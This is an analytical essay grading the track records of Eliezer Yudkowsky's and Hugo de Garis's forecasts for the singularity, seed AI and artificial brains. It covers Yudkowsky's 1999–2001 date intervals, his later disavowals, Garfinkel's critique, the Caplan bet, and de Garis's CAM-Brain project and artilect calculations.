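He also cited nanotechnology, which had moved "waay faster" than he expected. That is a good reason to want AI sooner if you believe it is in a race with nanotechnology, but it gives little reason to think AI will arrive sooner. Nanotechnology could speed up AI by supplying better computers, but his 2008 date relied on a cluster of ordinary ones. He said that cognitive science, commercial AI and public interest in the Singularity had also moved faster than expected, though to a lesser extent. Faster progress in cognitive science and AI would be relevant evidence, but he gave no examples.

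The last reason was that Yudkowsky had changed the question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine himself ever drawing a Social Security pension. Now he asked when he would need to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. He was 21 and would not reach pension age until the 2040s, so the old question had the same answer whether the Singularity came in 2008 or 2035, and he had no need to be precise. The new question calls for an early date, because someone who plans for a late one may run out of time. This is a sensible reason to quote a different year, but it isn't evidence that AI was any closer, so part of the 17-year move may not have been a change of mind.

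Yudkowsky was not the only list member to move his dates earlier. Dan Clemmensen, who in 1996 had predicted a singularity within ten years, wrote that everybody he knew of who had changed a prediction had made it earlier. He seemed to find this encouraging, although he also called his own prediction "arbitrary". People who read the same list and share the same hopes can easily shift their dates in the same direction without learning anything new about AI.

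### From a best guess to an interval

During 2001 Yudkowsky also became more willing to say how sure he was. In July he told list members under 40 that they had a "cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age. He said that if something unexpected went wrong, the Singularity would be delayed until 2020, not 2030, and "it'll be all over, one way or the other, before 2030". When another member asked for arguments based on numbers and facts, Yudkowsky said they would do no good, because anyone can prove anything with enough slack in the numbers. He relied on his feel for the technologies and what he heard when he put his "ear to the ground".

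That is a fair criticism of extrapolation, including Yudkowsky's own in *Staring into the Singularity*. But distrusting the numbers should have made him less certain, and he was ruling out any date after 2030.

In October Yudkowsky gave his forecast as a probability curve, which peaked between 2008 and 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. He assumed that the Singularity Institute existed and that world events went on more or less as usual, without a nuclear war or a crusade against technology. A day later he wrote that 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum". He would extend the range to 2025, but no further, if there were no organised drive for the Singularity. He called a forecast of 2050 "absurd", though he accepted that he might be mistaken ("If I'm wrong, I'm wrong"). Clemmensen had just told the list that most mainstream projections fell between 2020 and 2050,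 so Yudkowsky was giving little probability to the years that most other forecasters favoured.

On 22 January 2002 Yudkowsky again gave the interval as 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015". Some years later he recalled that he had taken his "real guess" of 2008 to 2015 and moved both ends outward until the Singularity seemed unlikely to come before or after them. People have quoted this recollection in later arguments about his record, and the January 2002 message supports it because it contains both ranges. He was already using the outer range in October 2001.

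With this method, Yudkowsky added three years at the beginning of the interval and five at the end. Five extra years might cover the delays of a project that basically works, such as a shortage of money, a false start or difficult programming, but not a wrong design, which could delay the project by decades. He judged what seemed unlikely using the same beliefs that had produced his guess, so the interval could allow only for small mistakes.

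A much-quoted 2001 prediction about the Institute's own AI gives the same years, but it exists in two versions. In the version Garfinkel quotes, a "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Boys Who Cried AI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an entry in an anonymous list of failed predictions, instead describes the final stage of seed AI as "going critical" in those years. The entry cites Garfinkel's essay, but the estimate he discusses there has the "transhumanity" wording. Yudkowsky's messages from October 2001 confirm the dates but not the phrase "going critical", so it shouldn't be treated as his. The prediction's grade is the same either way, because no AI of the Institute's reached transhumanity or went critical.

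The prediction shows how closely Yudkowsky's targets had come to match his expectations. In January 2000 he was aiming for 2010 but expected AI in 2020 at the current rate. By late 2001 the Institute hoped to finish in about 2008, and he thought the Singularity was most likely to come between 2008 and 2010, so he could no longer explain a miss by saying that he had only been setting a goal.

### What the Institute had built by 2010

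The Singularity Institute never built a seed AI. It began in July 2000 with the official mission to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it received tax-exempt status the following spring. According to Timelines, it began developing the Flare language in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still writing about the need for "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract with a book about rationality.

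The Institute's theoretical work included Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, published in 2001, and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he circulated in draft in 2002. Garfinkel says he hasn't properly studied the technical papers, but his impression is that they haven't been of much clear use in developing AI. If he's right, the main reason for moving the date to 2008, that Yudkowsky had worked out how to build a mind, was wrong. A failure to raise money can't fully explain the missed date, because a good design would still have been useful to someone else later.

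In 2008, the Institute gave a grant to help found OpenCog, an attempt to build AGI and the closest thing to the open-source project of January 2000. Goertzel directed the work, and Google funded 11 interns who joined it that summer. Most of the code came from his company, Novamente. The Institute soon gave OpenCog less priority, and Goertzel stepped down as the Institute's director of research in 2010.

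By then the Singularity Institute was mostly working on things other than the goals Yudkowsky had set dates for. It had held the Singularity Summit, a public conference, every year since 2006, and Yudkowsky had started LessWrong, a website about rationality, in 2009. In 2010 the institute changed its official mission from developing a safe AGI to developing "the theory and particulars" of one. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) opens with a letter from the president, who describes the institute as a leader in studying the impact of advanced AI and a networking centre for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors.

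### Grades for the targets and the expectations

| Statement | Target or wish | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | 2005 | 2020 at the current rate | Both missed |
| October 1999 | 8 January 2008 | None | Missed |
| January 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | 2020 at the current rate | Both missed |
| January 2001 | None | 2008, with a range up to 2020 | Missed |
| July 2001 | None | Everything settled before 2030, by a singularity or a disaster | Open |
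| October 2001 | None | 90% between 2005 and 2020, or 2005 to 2025 without an organised drive | Missed |

The missed targets that Yudkowsky set in 1999 and 2000 are weak evidence of his judgement as a forecaster, because he stated that 2010 wasn't the most likely date and had a reason for aiming at it anyway. They are stronger evidence of his judgement as a planner, since he aimed for a fourfold acceleration of AI with a budget of $100,000 a year.

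The October 2001 forecast should be judged much more harshly. It included a probability, and its conditions held, since there was no nuclear war and nobody banned the technology. Even if a small nonprofit did not amount to an organised drive, that would only extend the deadline to 2025, which has also passed.

A forecaster whose 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated will still miss one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't prove overconfidence. But Yudkowsky's 95% interval for nanotechnology failed as well. If the two forecasts were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss both only once in 200 tries. The real probability is higher because both forecasts came from the same sense that technology was about to speed up enormously, but it is still low enough to suggest that his intervals were much too narrow.

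His revisions between 1999 and 2001 also made his forecasts less accurate. As of December 2026, the old date of 2025 is wrong by about a year, 2020 by about six years, and 2008 by almost 18.

The July 2001 claim is the only one still open. Yudkowsky considered it so safe that he felt no anxiety about looking like an idiot in thirty years. It is also the easiest to satisfy, because it requires only that either a singularity or a global catastrophe happen before 2030.

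## How Yudkowsky disowned his early dates, and whether they still count

Yudkowsky says on his personal website that he considers everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". The page has no date, but it mentions a book due in late 2006, so some of the text probably dates from around then. He has also told readers on the site to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". In an older wording, he added that 2002 and 2003 were "an iffy call".

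The choice of cut-off affects only the message of January 2002, which repeated the 90% interval from October 2001. The 2021 calculation, the targets of 2005, 2008 and 2010, and the original interval all date from before the end of 2001.

In this blanket statement, Yudkowsky tells readers not to rely on his old work, but not what was wrong with it. He is more specific about one paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which he no longer considers useful for building an AI from scratch. That comes close to retracting his main reason for the 2008 date, that he had worked out how to build a mind. He also writes that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, the trend he had used to get 2021.

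### What he rejected about goals and about timing

In autobiographical posts in 2008, Yudkowsky described a much larger mistake than a wrong date. As a teenager he had reasoned that if anything is truly right or wrong, a superintelligence would find out what is right and do it. If nothing is, then no outcome is worse than any other. Either way, he thought, someone should build a superintelligence as soon as possible. He later realised that two equally intelligent machines could have opposite goals, so intelligence alone wouldn't make a machine good.

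This gave him a reason to drop his target dates, because rushing to build an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, but no reason to change his estimate of when AI would be possible. By December 2004 he thought a safe AI was harder to build than a self-improving one with no safeguards, which would slow his own project but not those of people who ignored safety.

In the same 2004 message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote that he had learned "the hard way" that you can't say how difficult a problem is unless you know exactly how to solve it. He didn't mention his old forecasts, but the lesson applies to the 2008 date, since he had allowed seven years for a design he hadn't yet written down.

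He still thought about early dates, though. In the message, he complained that AI academics who could accept human-level AI within 30 years had no daring left to consider transhuman intelligence within 20 years or recursive self-improvement within 10. Those periods ended in 2024 and 2014. These were ideas he thought people should be willing to consider, so it would be unfair to grade them as forecasts.

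### The case against dating AGI

Seventeen years later, Yudkowsky turned the lesson into a general argument. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote a series of imaginary conversations with those who had used the brain or evolution to predict when AGI would arrive. They included Moravec and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder for which Cotra had written a 2020 report with a median date of 2050.

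He argued that the date depends on three things:

- the computing power available, which forecasters can measure and extrapolate
- knowledge of how to build minds, which is much harder to measure
- how much computing power AGI requires at any given level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing"

In symbols, if *C* is the available computing power, *K* is knowledge and *R* is the computing power required, AGI becomes possible when

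C(t) = R(K(t))

*C* rises over time and *R* falls as people learn more, so Yudkowsky expects the two lines to cross eventually. But a forecaster who can only draw the line for *C* can't tell when they will cross.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that with today's knowledge AGI would take a million times more computing power than anyone has, and that computing power doubles every 18 months, which means it grows tenfold every five years. Hardware alone then closes the gap in 30 years. If new methods also cut the requirement tenfold every decade, it takes 20 years. If they cut it tenfold every two and a half years, it takes ten. If the gap were a trillionfold instead, with the same hardware trend, those last two figures would be 40 years and 20.

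Moravec's record supports the argument. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec forecast in 1988 that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations per second by about 2010, which was his estimate of the brain's computing speed at the time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, so the hardware forecast was excellent, but AGI did not arrive with the hardware.

Yudkowsky also compared computing power with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He thought they would use computation just as differently, and that people accept comparisons of their computing power only because they don't know the details. This seems a bit too strong. Computing power limits what AI researchers can try in a way that a 20-watt supply never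 has, so the brain's computing power may be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive without being as useless as its wattage.

A reader who commented on the dialogue made a related objection. Over the history of AI, hardware has improved by many orders of magnitude, while human labour has grown by only a few. The reader argued that hardware has therefore probably caused more of the progress, and that forecasters are right to give it the most attention. If so, knowing one of the three factors is somewhat useful, even if it isn't enough to predict the year.

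Yudkowsky said that Cotra's method revealed almost nothing about the date, but also that its answer was predictably too late. He had an imaginary opponent ask how both could be true, and conceded that there was "some justice" in the complaint. He replied that the method was worthless and that, separately, his own view of AI happened to imply an earlier date. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", but admitted that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050".

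The argument works well against a single year with no margin of error, like the 2021 date Yudkowsky had published. It is much weaker against a broad probability distribution like Cotra's, because a forecaster can widen the range to allow for ignorance of all three factors. Yudkowsky replied that enough uncertainty should make people discard the calculation. But people still have to assume something about timing when they plan, and he accepted that he did too.

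### Whether he applied it to himself

The argument applies to the 2021 date, which rested on a hardware trend. Yudkowsky published the dialogue on 1 December 2021 and didn't mention his forecast for that year.

He did mention other early forecasts, rather reluctantly, after Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and suggested that he acknowledge the predictions of "a certain teenaged futurist". Yudkowsky quoted his 1999 estimates of 2020 for a seed AI and before 2015 for a nanotechnological war. He also recalled aiming for 2005 and having a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science-fiction convention. Later he wrote that the biological method "also didn't work when a certain teenager tried it", but asked readers to ignore that part. He thus admitted that he had used the method and that it had failed, but he did not name the calculation where he used it most directly.

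One of his excuses doesn't hold up. A character in the dialogue complains that the young futurist gave no probabilities, and Yudkowsky answers that almost nobody did in 1999. But he attached probabilities to his nanotechnology dates on 1 January 2000 and to his Singularity dates in October 2001, so he knew how to express uncertainty, though he expressed far too little.

He also said that his younger self was "not completely foolish" to aim for 2005, because the correct answer at the time was "I don't know". That is a fair defence of aiming for 2005, but it counts against the interval, since someone who doesn't know when AI will arrive shouldn't be 90% sure it will arrive by 2020.

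Yudkowsky kept more of his old thinking than "a different person" suggests. In 2021 he repeated his 2001 argument about slow neurons, including the spreadsheet comparison, and said he was certain that AI could need less computing power than the brain. He may well be right. In 2001 the argument had helped move his date from 2025 to 2008, but in 2021 he no longer thought it could be used to predict a date.

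### Garfinkel's challenge

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post arguing that humanity had almost no chance of surviving AI and should aim to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel thought that many people, especially newcomers, were becoming more frightened than the evidence justified because they trusted Yudkowsky's judgement. That June Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which argues that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

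Garfinkel offered the early forecasts as his two clearest examples. He accepted that it might be unfair to cite something Yudkowsky wrote at about twenty, but gave several reasons for doing it anyway. The nanotechnology forecast, much like the current one, was a confident outlying prediction that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Yudkowsky had already thought about the subject a lot, and it wasn't clear when he had changed his mind. Garfinkel also didn't think twenty was all that young.

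Garfinkel's other examples were more disputable. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had pictured a small team that finds some deep insights, goes down to a basement and writes an AI able to reprogram itself. Garfinkel thought recent AI made this look very unlikely, because it needed enormous amounts of data and computing power. The debate bears on the disavowal because it took place years after 2002. Garfinkel also quoted a recruitment page, online by 2005, on which Yudkowsky said a newer theory might let the project "get by with fewer people" if they were brilliant. Yudkowsky had stopped giving years by then, but he was still very confident in what a few people with the right theory could do.

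Garfinkel's last criticism was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. In his autobiographical posts, Yudkowsky explained why he had been slow to worry about AI's goals, but not why his forecasts had failed. A defender pointed Garfinkel to the passage about the teenaged futurist, which Yudkowsky had published six months earlier and which is the closest thing to an answer from Yudkowsky himself. In it he says that he dislikes people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better, and that his willingness to be "plainly and simply wrong" had helped him notice his errors. Garfinkel was therefore wrong if he meant that Yudkowsky had acknowledged nothing, but right that Yudkowsky had not properly explained what went wrong.

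Some of Yudkowsky's defenders objected to using such old material. One compared it to digging up someone's high-school essays. Garfinkel replied that high-school students don't usually decide that a technology will kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. That seems right, and the comparison is even worse for the dates, because Yudkowsky was 22 and already working full-time on the problem when he gave the October 2001 interval.

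The same defender pointed out that Yudkowsky had called the 2001 prediction of an AI between 2005 and 2020 "only a guess" that depended on funding. The defender thought it sounded more like a 70% interval than a 90% one, but Yudkowsky gave the same years a 90% probability on the mailing list, so it was a 90% interval.

Yudkowsky's retraction doesn't improve his forecasting record, because a missed forecast is still a miss after it is withdrawn. It does suggest he is less likely to repeat the mistake, provided that he identified it and changed what he does. He has done this fairly well with dates, since he rejected his earlier method and mostly stopped naming years. It is much harder to tell whether he has corrected his overconfidence. Yudkowsky doesn't explain in his disavowals why he had been so sure before, and Garfinkel worried that he had become nearly certain about a different question.

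The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a better objection. He argued that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving reliable probabilities. Ngo did agree that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. Ngo's point is strong when choosing which ideas to examine, but Garfinkel's distinction matters more when deciding how far to trust a date or a percentage.

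Another defence is that the early dates weren't so bad compared with the alternatives. In 1999 most people would have said AGI was centuries away or a fantasy, while Yudkowsky said 2020. This could turn out to be a good argument. If superhuman AI arrives before 2035, his 2020 will have been closer than Cotra's 2050, and if it arrives before 2029, even 2008 will have been closer. But a closer date doesn't justify the interval around it. Someone who said "90% by 2020" was badly overconfident, even if they missed by no more than someone who said "2020, but I really don't know".

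Garfinkel later conceded that his post hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's errors against his long experience, so its conclusion about deference lacked support. He had originally wanted to claim that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but dropped the claim because he couldn't show that his examples were representative. One commenter noted that both of the clear misses came from the same, very early stage. Garfinkel still thought they suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The misses are convincing evidence of such a bias in Yudkowsky at 22, but weaker evidence of one in his forties. They have no bearing on whether his arguments about AI's goals are sound, which Garfinkel mostly didn't discuss.

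### What he has committed to since

Yudkowsky's best-known later commitment is a bet he made in January 2017 with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan paid him $100 at the start, because Yudkowsky couldn't collect any winnings after the world ended. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless uncontrolled AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms of the bet, the world hasn't ended if people are still living on the Earth's surface.

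At first sight, the bet implies that Yudkowsky thought the world was at least 50% likely to end by 2030. If *p* is that probability, he breaks even when

100 = 200 × (1 − p), which gives p = 50%

But this assumes that he doesn't care whether he has the money in 2017 or in 2030. Repaying double the $100 after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone willing to pay that much to have money sooner would accept the terms even if they thought the world was perfectly safe. The stakes are also tiny. Yudkowsky warned that the bet needn't reflect a strong opinion, and explained it partly as a joke: Caplan had never lost a bet, so it would be good to have him betting on the world's survival. The odds are weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's expectations than his remark that, when he imagined what to ask for, getting past 2030 seemed like the most he could reasonably hope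 for.

The bet has the same deadline as Yudkowsky's July 2001 claim that everything would be over, "one way or the other", before 2030. If a singularity happened by then and left people alive, the 2001 claim would be correct, but he would lose the bet and have to pay $200.

Yudkowsky has been more willing to put numbers on narrower achievements. In early 2022 he gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, gave it 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky only modestly, because "at least 16%" didn't commit him to thinking it likely.

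In February 2024 Yudkowsky told the *Guardian* that, if forced to put probabilities on it, he thought humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50", though it could be two years or ten. That gives a range of 2026 to 2034, with 2029 near the middle. Only the lower end has passed. He didn't say how likely the end was to come within that range, so a catastrophe in 2036 would fit his forecast poorly but wouldn't clearly refute it.

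In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the date of superhuman AI is very hard to predict and that their case doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky has since summed up his old reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know". He said that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late.

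Yudkowsky was right about the direction if AGI comes before 2050, which now looks much more likely than it did in 2020. But it is far easier to be right that a date is too late than to name the correct one. The book's main forecast is also harder to check than the ones he disowned, because it is conditional and has no deadline. It can't be proved wrong unless somebody builds a superintelligence, and if it is right, nobody will survive to confirm it.

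## De Garis's dates for artificial brains and artilects

De Garis set short deadlines for the artificial brains he was building and much longer ones for "artilects", his word for machines vastly more intelligent than people. The two sets of forecasts need to be judged separately, because his own project could fail without delaying anyone else's work. De Garis (2001) wrote in *The Artilect War* that others would succeed even if he didn't.

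### How CAM-Brain was meant to work

For his PhD in Brussels, de Garis evolved small neural networks that each made a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy do one thing, such as walk, turn or peck at food. He recalled in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, a 1996 conference paper, that nearly every network he tried to evolve worked. He decided he could build a brain by evolving thousands of networks and joining them together. But Lizzy moved more slowly on the screen with every network he added, so he needed much faster hardware. In 1993 he started the CAM-Brain project at ATR, a research laboratory near Kyoto.

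The method had four steps:

1. **Growth.** The hardware holds a grid of cells called a cellular automaton, in which each cell changes state at every tick of a clock, depending on its own state and its neighbours'. A string of instructions such as "extend", "turn left" and "split" makes trails grow through the grid. Where trails meet, they form connections like those between nerve cells.
2. **Testing.** The machine sends signals through the network and scores how closely the output matches what the engineer asked for.
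3. **Selection.** The machine keeps the instruction strings with the best scores, mixes and randomly alters them, and grows a new generation. One run could involve 60,000 tests.
4. **Assembly.** The finished network, a "module" of about 1,000 neurons, goes into memory. People decide what each module should do and how to wire thousands of them into a brain.

De Garis thought a great advantage of the first three steps was that nobody had to understand the result. As long as the scores kept rising, a network could be more complicated than anything a person could design. The fourth step lacked this advantage because it was ordinary human design on an enormous scale.

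In the 1996 paper he calculated that the machines could be fast enough by 2001. Ten of the best existing machines, MIT's CAM-8, would take about five months to evolve a million neurons. He assumed that the speed and the density of electronics would each double every two years for eight years, making each 16 times better:

5 months ÷ (16 × 16) ≈ 14 hours for a million neurons

14 hours × 1,000 ≈ 19 months for a billion neurons

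A hundred machines would take two months. But de Garis was writing in December 1995, when 2001 was at most six years away. Six years of progress gives 8 × 8 instead of 16 × 16, so the job would take four times as long, or over six years on ten machines and about eight months on a hundred. That was still possible if someone paid for the hundred machines.

Staffing was a more serious bottleneck. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, allowed half an hour of an engineer's time to specify each module, so four engineers could design a 32,000-module brain in two years. A billion neurons would need about 870,000 modules, which would take nearly 110 engineers two years to design. In early 1996 about ten people were working on the project, including those at ATR's partner NTT.

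### A billion neurons and a robot kitten

De Garis had been announcing since 1993 that he would build a brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Other researchers laughed at him because they were working with tens or hundreds. In December 1997 the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick checked de Garis's website to see whether he was on schedule. He found a statement that the group already had 10 million neurons and expected to reach the target on time, and posted it to a mailing list in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains* (Broderick 1997). De Garis made the same claim in the abstract of a seminar he gave at George Mason University, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*. But neuron counts don't measure progress towards a brain well. In 1996 he had covered eight square metres of poster with 100,000 neurons that did nothing useful together.

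A year later, in a report written in December 1998, de Garis and colleagues lowered the target to a maximum of 40 million neurons for 1999, but added that a billion was "still reachable if we really want". They were waiting for the CAM-Brain Machine, which the Colorado engineer Michael Korkin was building from 72 reprogrammable chips. To fit the neural model onto those chips, the team had cut each signal to a single bit, and they admitted that this might limit what the modules could evolve to do.

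In software simulations, the simplified modules had done some small tasks reasonably well. One did not fire for 30 clock ticks, then fired for 20 and stopped. Another responded strongly to a line moving down an artificial retina and only weakly to random dots.

The first brain was supposed to control Robokoneko, a life-sized robot kitten with 23 motors. De Garis wanted a robot that even people without a PhD could see was controlled by a brain, and he hoped the publicity would bring in money after 2001. ATR was to build the brain in 1999. In December 1998 the team had a mechanical design for the kitten but hadn't begun simulating its movements. The next month, Bioprocess Online (1999) reported that the developers couldn't predict how the brain would perform in the kitten. They had little evidence because they hadn't built the brain yet.

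The first CAM-Brain Machine reached Kyoto in early 1999 with faults that Korkin didn't finish fixing until the middle of 2000. The manufacturer had discontinued the machine's chips, so he had to fight for the remaining stock and test it himself, with one full-time assistant. By then de Garis had left ATR, which let about two-thirds of his division go at the end of 1999, and had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels.

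In early 2001 de Garis and a small team at Starlab were still evolving modules one at a time. Some wouldn't evolve at all, and he had no theory of why. "I still do not have an artificial brain to show off to people," he wrote. He planned to move on to systems of tens of modules, then hundreds, then thousands.

De Garis still defended his billion-neuron forecast, noting that the machine could handle 75 million neurons, which he called "only one order of magnitude off". That was fair as a description of the hardware, and going from 16 neurons in a network to a machine with room for 75 million was a real achievement. But he had promised a brain, and he hadn't yet assembled even a small system of modules, though the machine had room for 64,000.

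### Brussels, Utah and Xiamen

The billion-neuron target then moved to about 2005. In February 2001 de Garis (2001) wrote in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* that the next generation of artificial brain should have a billion neurons in about four years. The Brussels government had given him a million dollars to build a brain for a small robot with hundreds of behaviours, but before the end of the year he was at Utah State University. *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (de Garis, Korkin and Fehr, 2001) still presented the hardware as a tool for building the kitten's brain.

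He tried again in China. In a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, he described the China-Brain project at Xiamen University, which had 3 million yuan to build a brain of 15,000 evolved modules in four years from early 2008. The plan was much more modest than the one in Japan, with fewer than half as many modules as ATR's machine could hold in 1999 and a total budget of roughly $400,000, less than the $500,000 price of one CAM-Brain Machine. One person spending half an hour on each module could specify them all in about four years, so the plan was realistic if the modules evolved reliably.

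De Garis retired in 2010, about halfway through the four years. Danaylov (2012) profiled him in *Hugo de Garis on AI* a few months after they ended. Danaylov mentions that de Garis had edited a journal issue on artificial brains with Goertzel, and writes that in Xiamen he "was building" China's first artificial brain. If de Garis had finished it, Danaylov would surely have said so in such a friendly profile.

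| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brain for the robot kitten | 1999 | Missed |
| Brain with a billion neurons | 2001 | Missed, with hardware for 75 million and no brain |
| Next-generation brain with a billion neurons | About 2005 | Missed, since in 2008 he was planning only 15,000 modules |
| "Artificial brains of a sort" | 2011 | Probably missed, though the wording is vague |
| China-Brain, with 15,000 modules | Early 2012 | Probably missed |

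The test in the fourth row comes from de Garis himself, who wrote in 2001 that his work would have been a failure if artificial brains of a sort did not exist within a decade. Bad luck with chips and employers explains some of the delay in Japan, but not why the project's target fell from a billion neurons to perhaps 15 million over fifteen years.

### The artilect moves from 2039 to 2100

De Garis first dated the artilect in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), an essay he wrote in May 1989, four years before CAM-Brain. He expected "brain-like computers containing millions if not billions of artificial neurons" within one to two human generations. He thought researchers would use these machines to discover how the brain works and then build better ones. Later in the essay he gave the time frame for both brain-like computers and artilects as "20 to 50 years from now", or 2009 to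 2039.

He gave later dates once he had started building brains himself.

| Statement | Brain-like or near-human machines | Artilects | War over artilects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 essay | 2009 to 2039 | 2009 to 2039 | Possible, no date |
| 1996 paper | Brain building a leading industry by about 2016 | Late 21st century | No date, but a dominant political issue late in the century |
| 2001 text | Robots very useful by 2031 to 2041, with near-human AI taking "decades" | Not before 2031 to 2041, but possible by 2100 | Second half of the century, probably late |
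| 2008 paper | No year | This century | Late 21st century |
| 2012 interview | No year | No year | Second half of the century |

In 2001, de Garis was in his fifties and expected to live another 30 to 40 years. He wrote that nobody would build true artilects in that time, which he found very frustrating. That ruled them out until at least 2031, and perhaps 2041. He also hoped to persuade readers that people would be able to build them before the 22nd century. His earliest date was now at least 22 years later than in his 1989 essay, and his latest was about 60 years later.

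Part of that slip comes from a change in what he meant by an artilect. In 1989 he meant a highly intelligent machine that could redesign itself and would be far beyond people only "in the limit". By 2001 he meant a "godlike" machine, trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than people. A machine somewhat smarter than any person would probably have met the first definition but not the second. His experience may explain the rest of the slip, since by 2001 he had spent eight years learning how hard it was to build even a primitive brain.

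Journalists sometimes gave earlier dates than de Garis did. Bayley's introduction to an undated *Vice* interview from de Garis's time in Xiamen says that technology will cause a world war within the next 30 years, but when Bayley asked him about the war, de Garis put it in the late 21st century.

### One bit on every atom

De Garis based his confidence in artilects on a calculation about how much computing matter can do. In the 2008 paper he compared a brain with a machine that fits in the hand, stores one bit on each of its atoms and switches each bit in a femtosecond, which is a thousandth of a trillionth of a second:

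brain: 10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 10 bits per second = 10¹⁶ bits per second

machine: 10²⁴ atoms × 10¹⁵ switches per second = 10³⁹ bits per second

He rounded the second figure up to 10⁴⁰, which makes the machine a trillion trillion times faster than the brain. He then imagined a machine the size of an asteroid and put it at 10⁵² bits per second, a trillion trillion trillion times the brain's rate. (In the February 2001 essay the asteroid managed 10⁵⁵.)

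Errors in the inputs hardly matter. If the brain does a million times more computing than de Garis thought and the machine runs a trillion times more slowly than he thought, the machine is still ahead by a factor of 100,000. Matter can very probably do much more computing than brains do. But nobody can work out from a physical limit when engineers will get near it, so he still needed a date.

De Garis took the date from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, which he thought would reach one bit per atom in about 2020. For a flat chip, this is roughly right if the number doubles every year. A memory chip in 2001 held up to about a billion bits, and a square centimetre of silicon has about 10¹⁵ atoms on its surface. Going from one to the other takes 20 doublings. He gave the rate as "every year or two", so the doublings would end between 2021 and 2041.

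His figure of 10²⁴ atoms is also for a solid object, not a surface, so engineers would have to stack tens of millions of atomic layers and wire them together. Moore's law can't be used to predict when they could do that. De Garis expected such machines to assemble themselves, much as an embryo grows from a single cell, but he admitted that biologists would first have to understand embryos far better.

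A solid block of circuits also has a problem with heat. Ordinary computers constantly erase information. An AND gate, for instance, takes in two bits and puts out one, which isn't always enough to recover the inputs. Erasing a bit at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A hand-held machine erasing 10³⁹ bits a second would therefore give off about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than ten times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so de Garis was right that it would explode.

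De Garis's solution to the heat problem was reversible computing, in which every gate has as many outputs as inputs and no information gets erased. The computer works out an answer, copies it and then runs backwards to its starting state. He called the discovery that this is possible one of the greatest of the twentieth century. The physics is sound, but the reversible circuits that engineers know how to design give off less heat only when they switch more slowly, so he can't simply assume that one machine could switch in femtoseconds and give off almost no heat.

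De Garis predicted that memory chips would store one bit per atom by 2020, but no mass-produced memory did. He was right that it could be done, since researchers at IBM stored a bit on a single holmium atom in 2017, using a microscope and extreme cold.

### Where capacity becomes intelligence

The calculation so far concerns only bits per second. De Garis knew that this wasn't enough for intelligence, though some of his colleagues had accused him of forgetting it. In the February 2001 essay he conceded that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence" and called them prerequisites. In the 2008 paper he noted that the best supercomputers were close to his estimate of the brain's capacity, 10¹⁶ bits per second, and were still far from intelligent. He moved from capacity to intelligence in a single conditional sentence of that paper, which begins "If the artilect can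 be made intelligent, using neuroscience principles".

His argument that somebody would meet this condition starts from the fact that evolution built an intelligent brain out of molecules. This shows that it can be done, and scientists can copy the brain if they have to. He expected molecular robots to arrive between 2020 and 2030 and let neuroscientists see how the brain's circuits work. The neuroscientists would then develop an "intelligence theory" that explained why Einstein was cleverer than most people. Engineers could use it to plot intelligence against the features of the brain that produce it and extend the line.

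The existence of people is a good reason to think human-level machines are possible. Extrapolating beyond human level is much shakier, because all the data would come from human brains, and the differences between them are small compared with a factor of a trillion trillion. A feature that makes one person a little cleverer than another might stop helping, or start doing harm, just beyond the human range.

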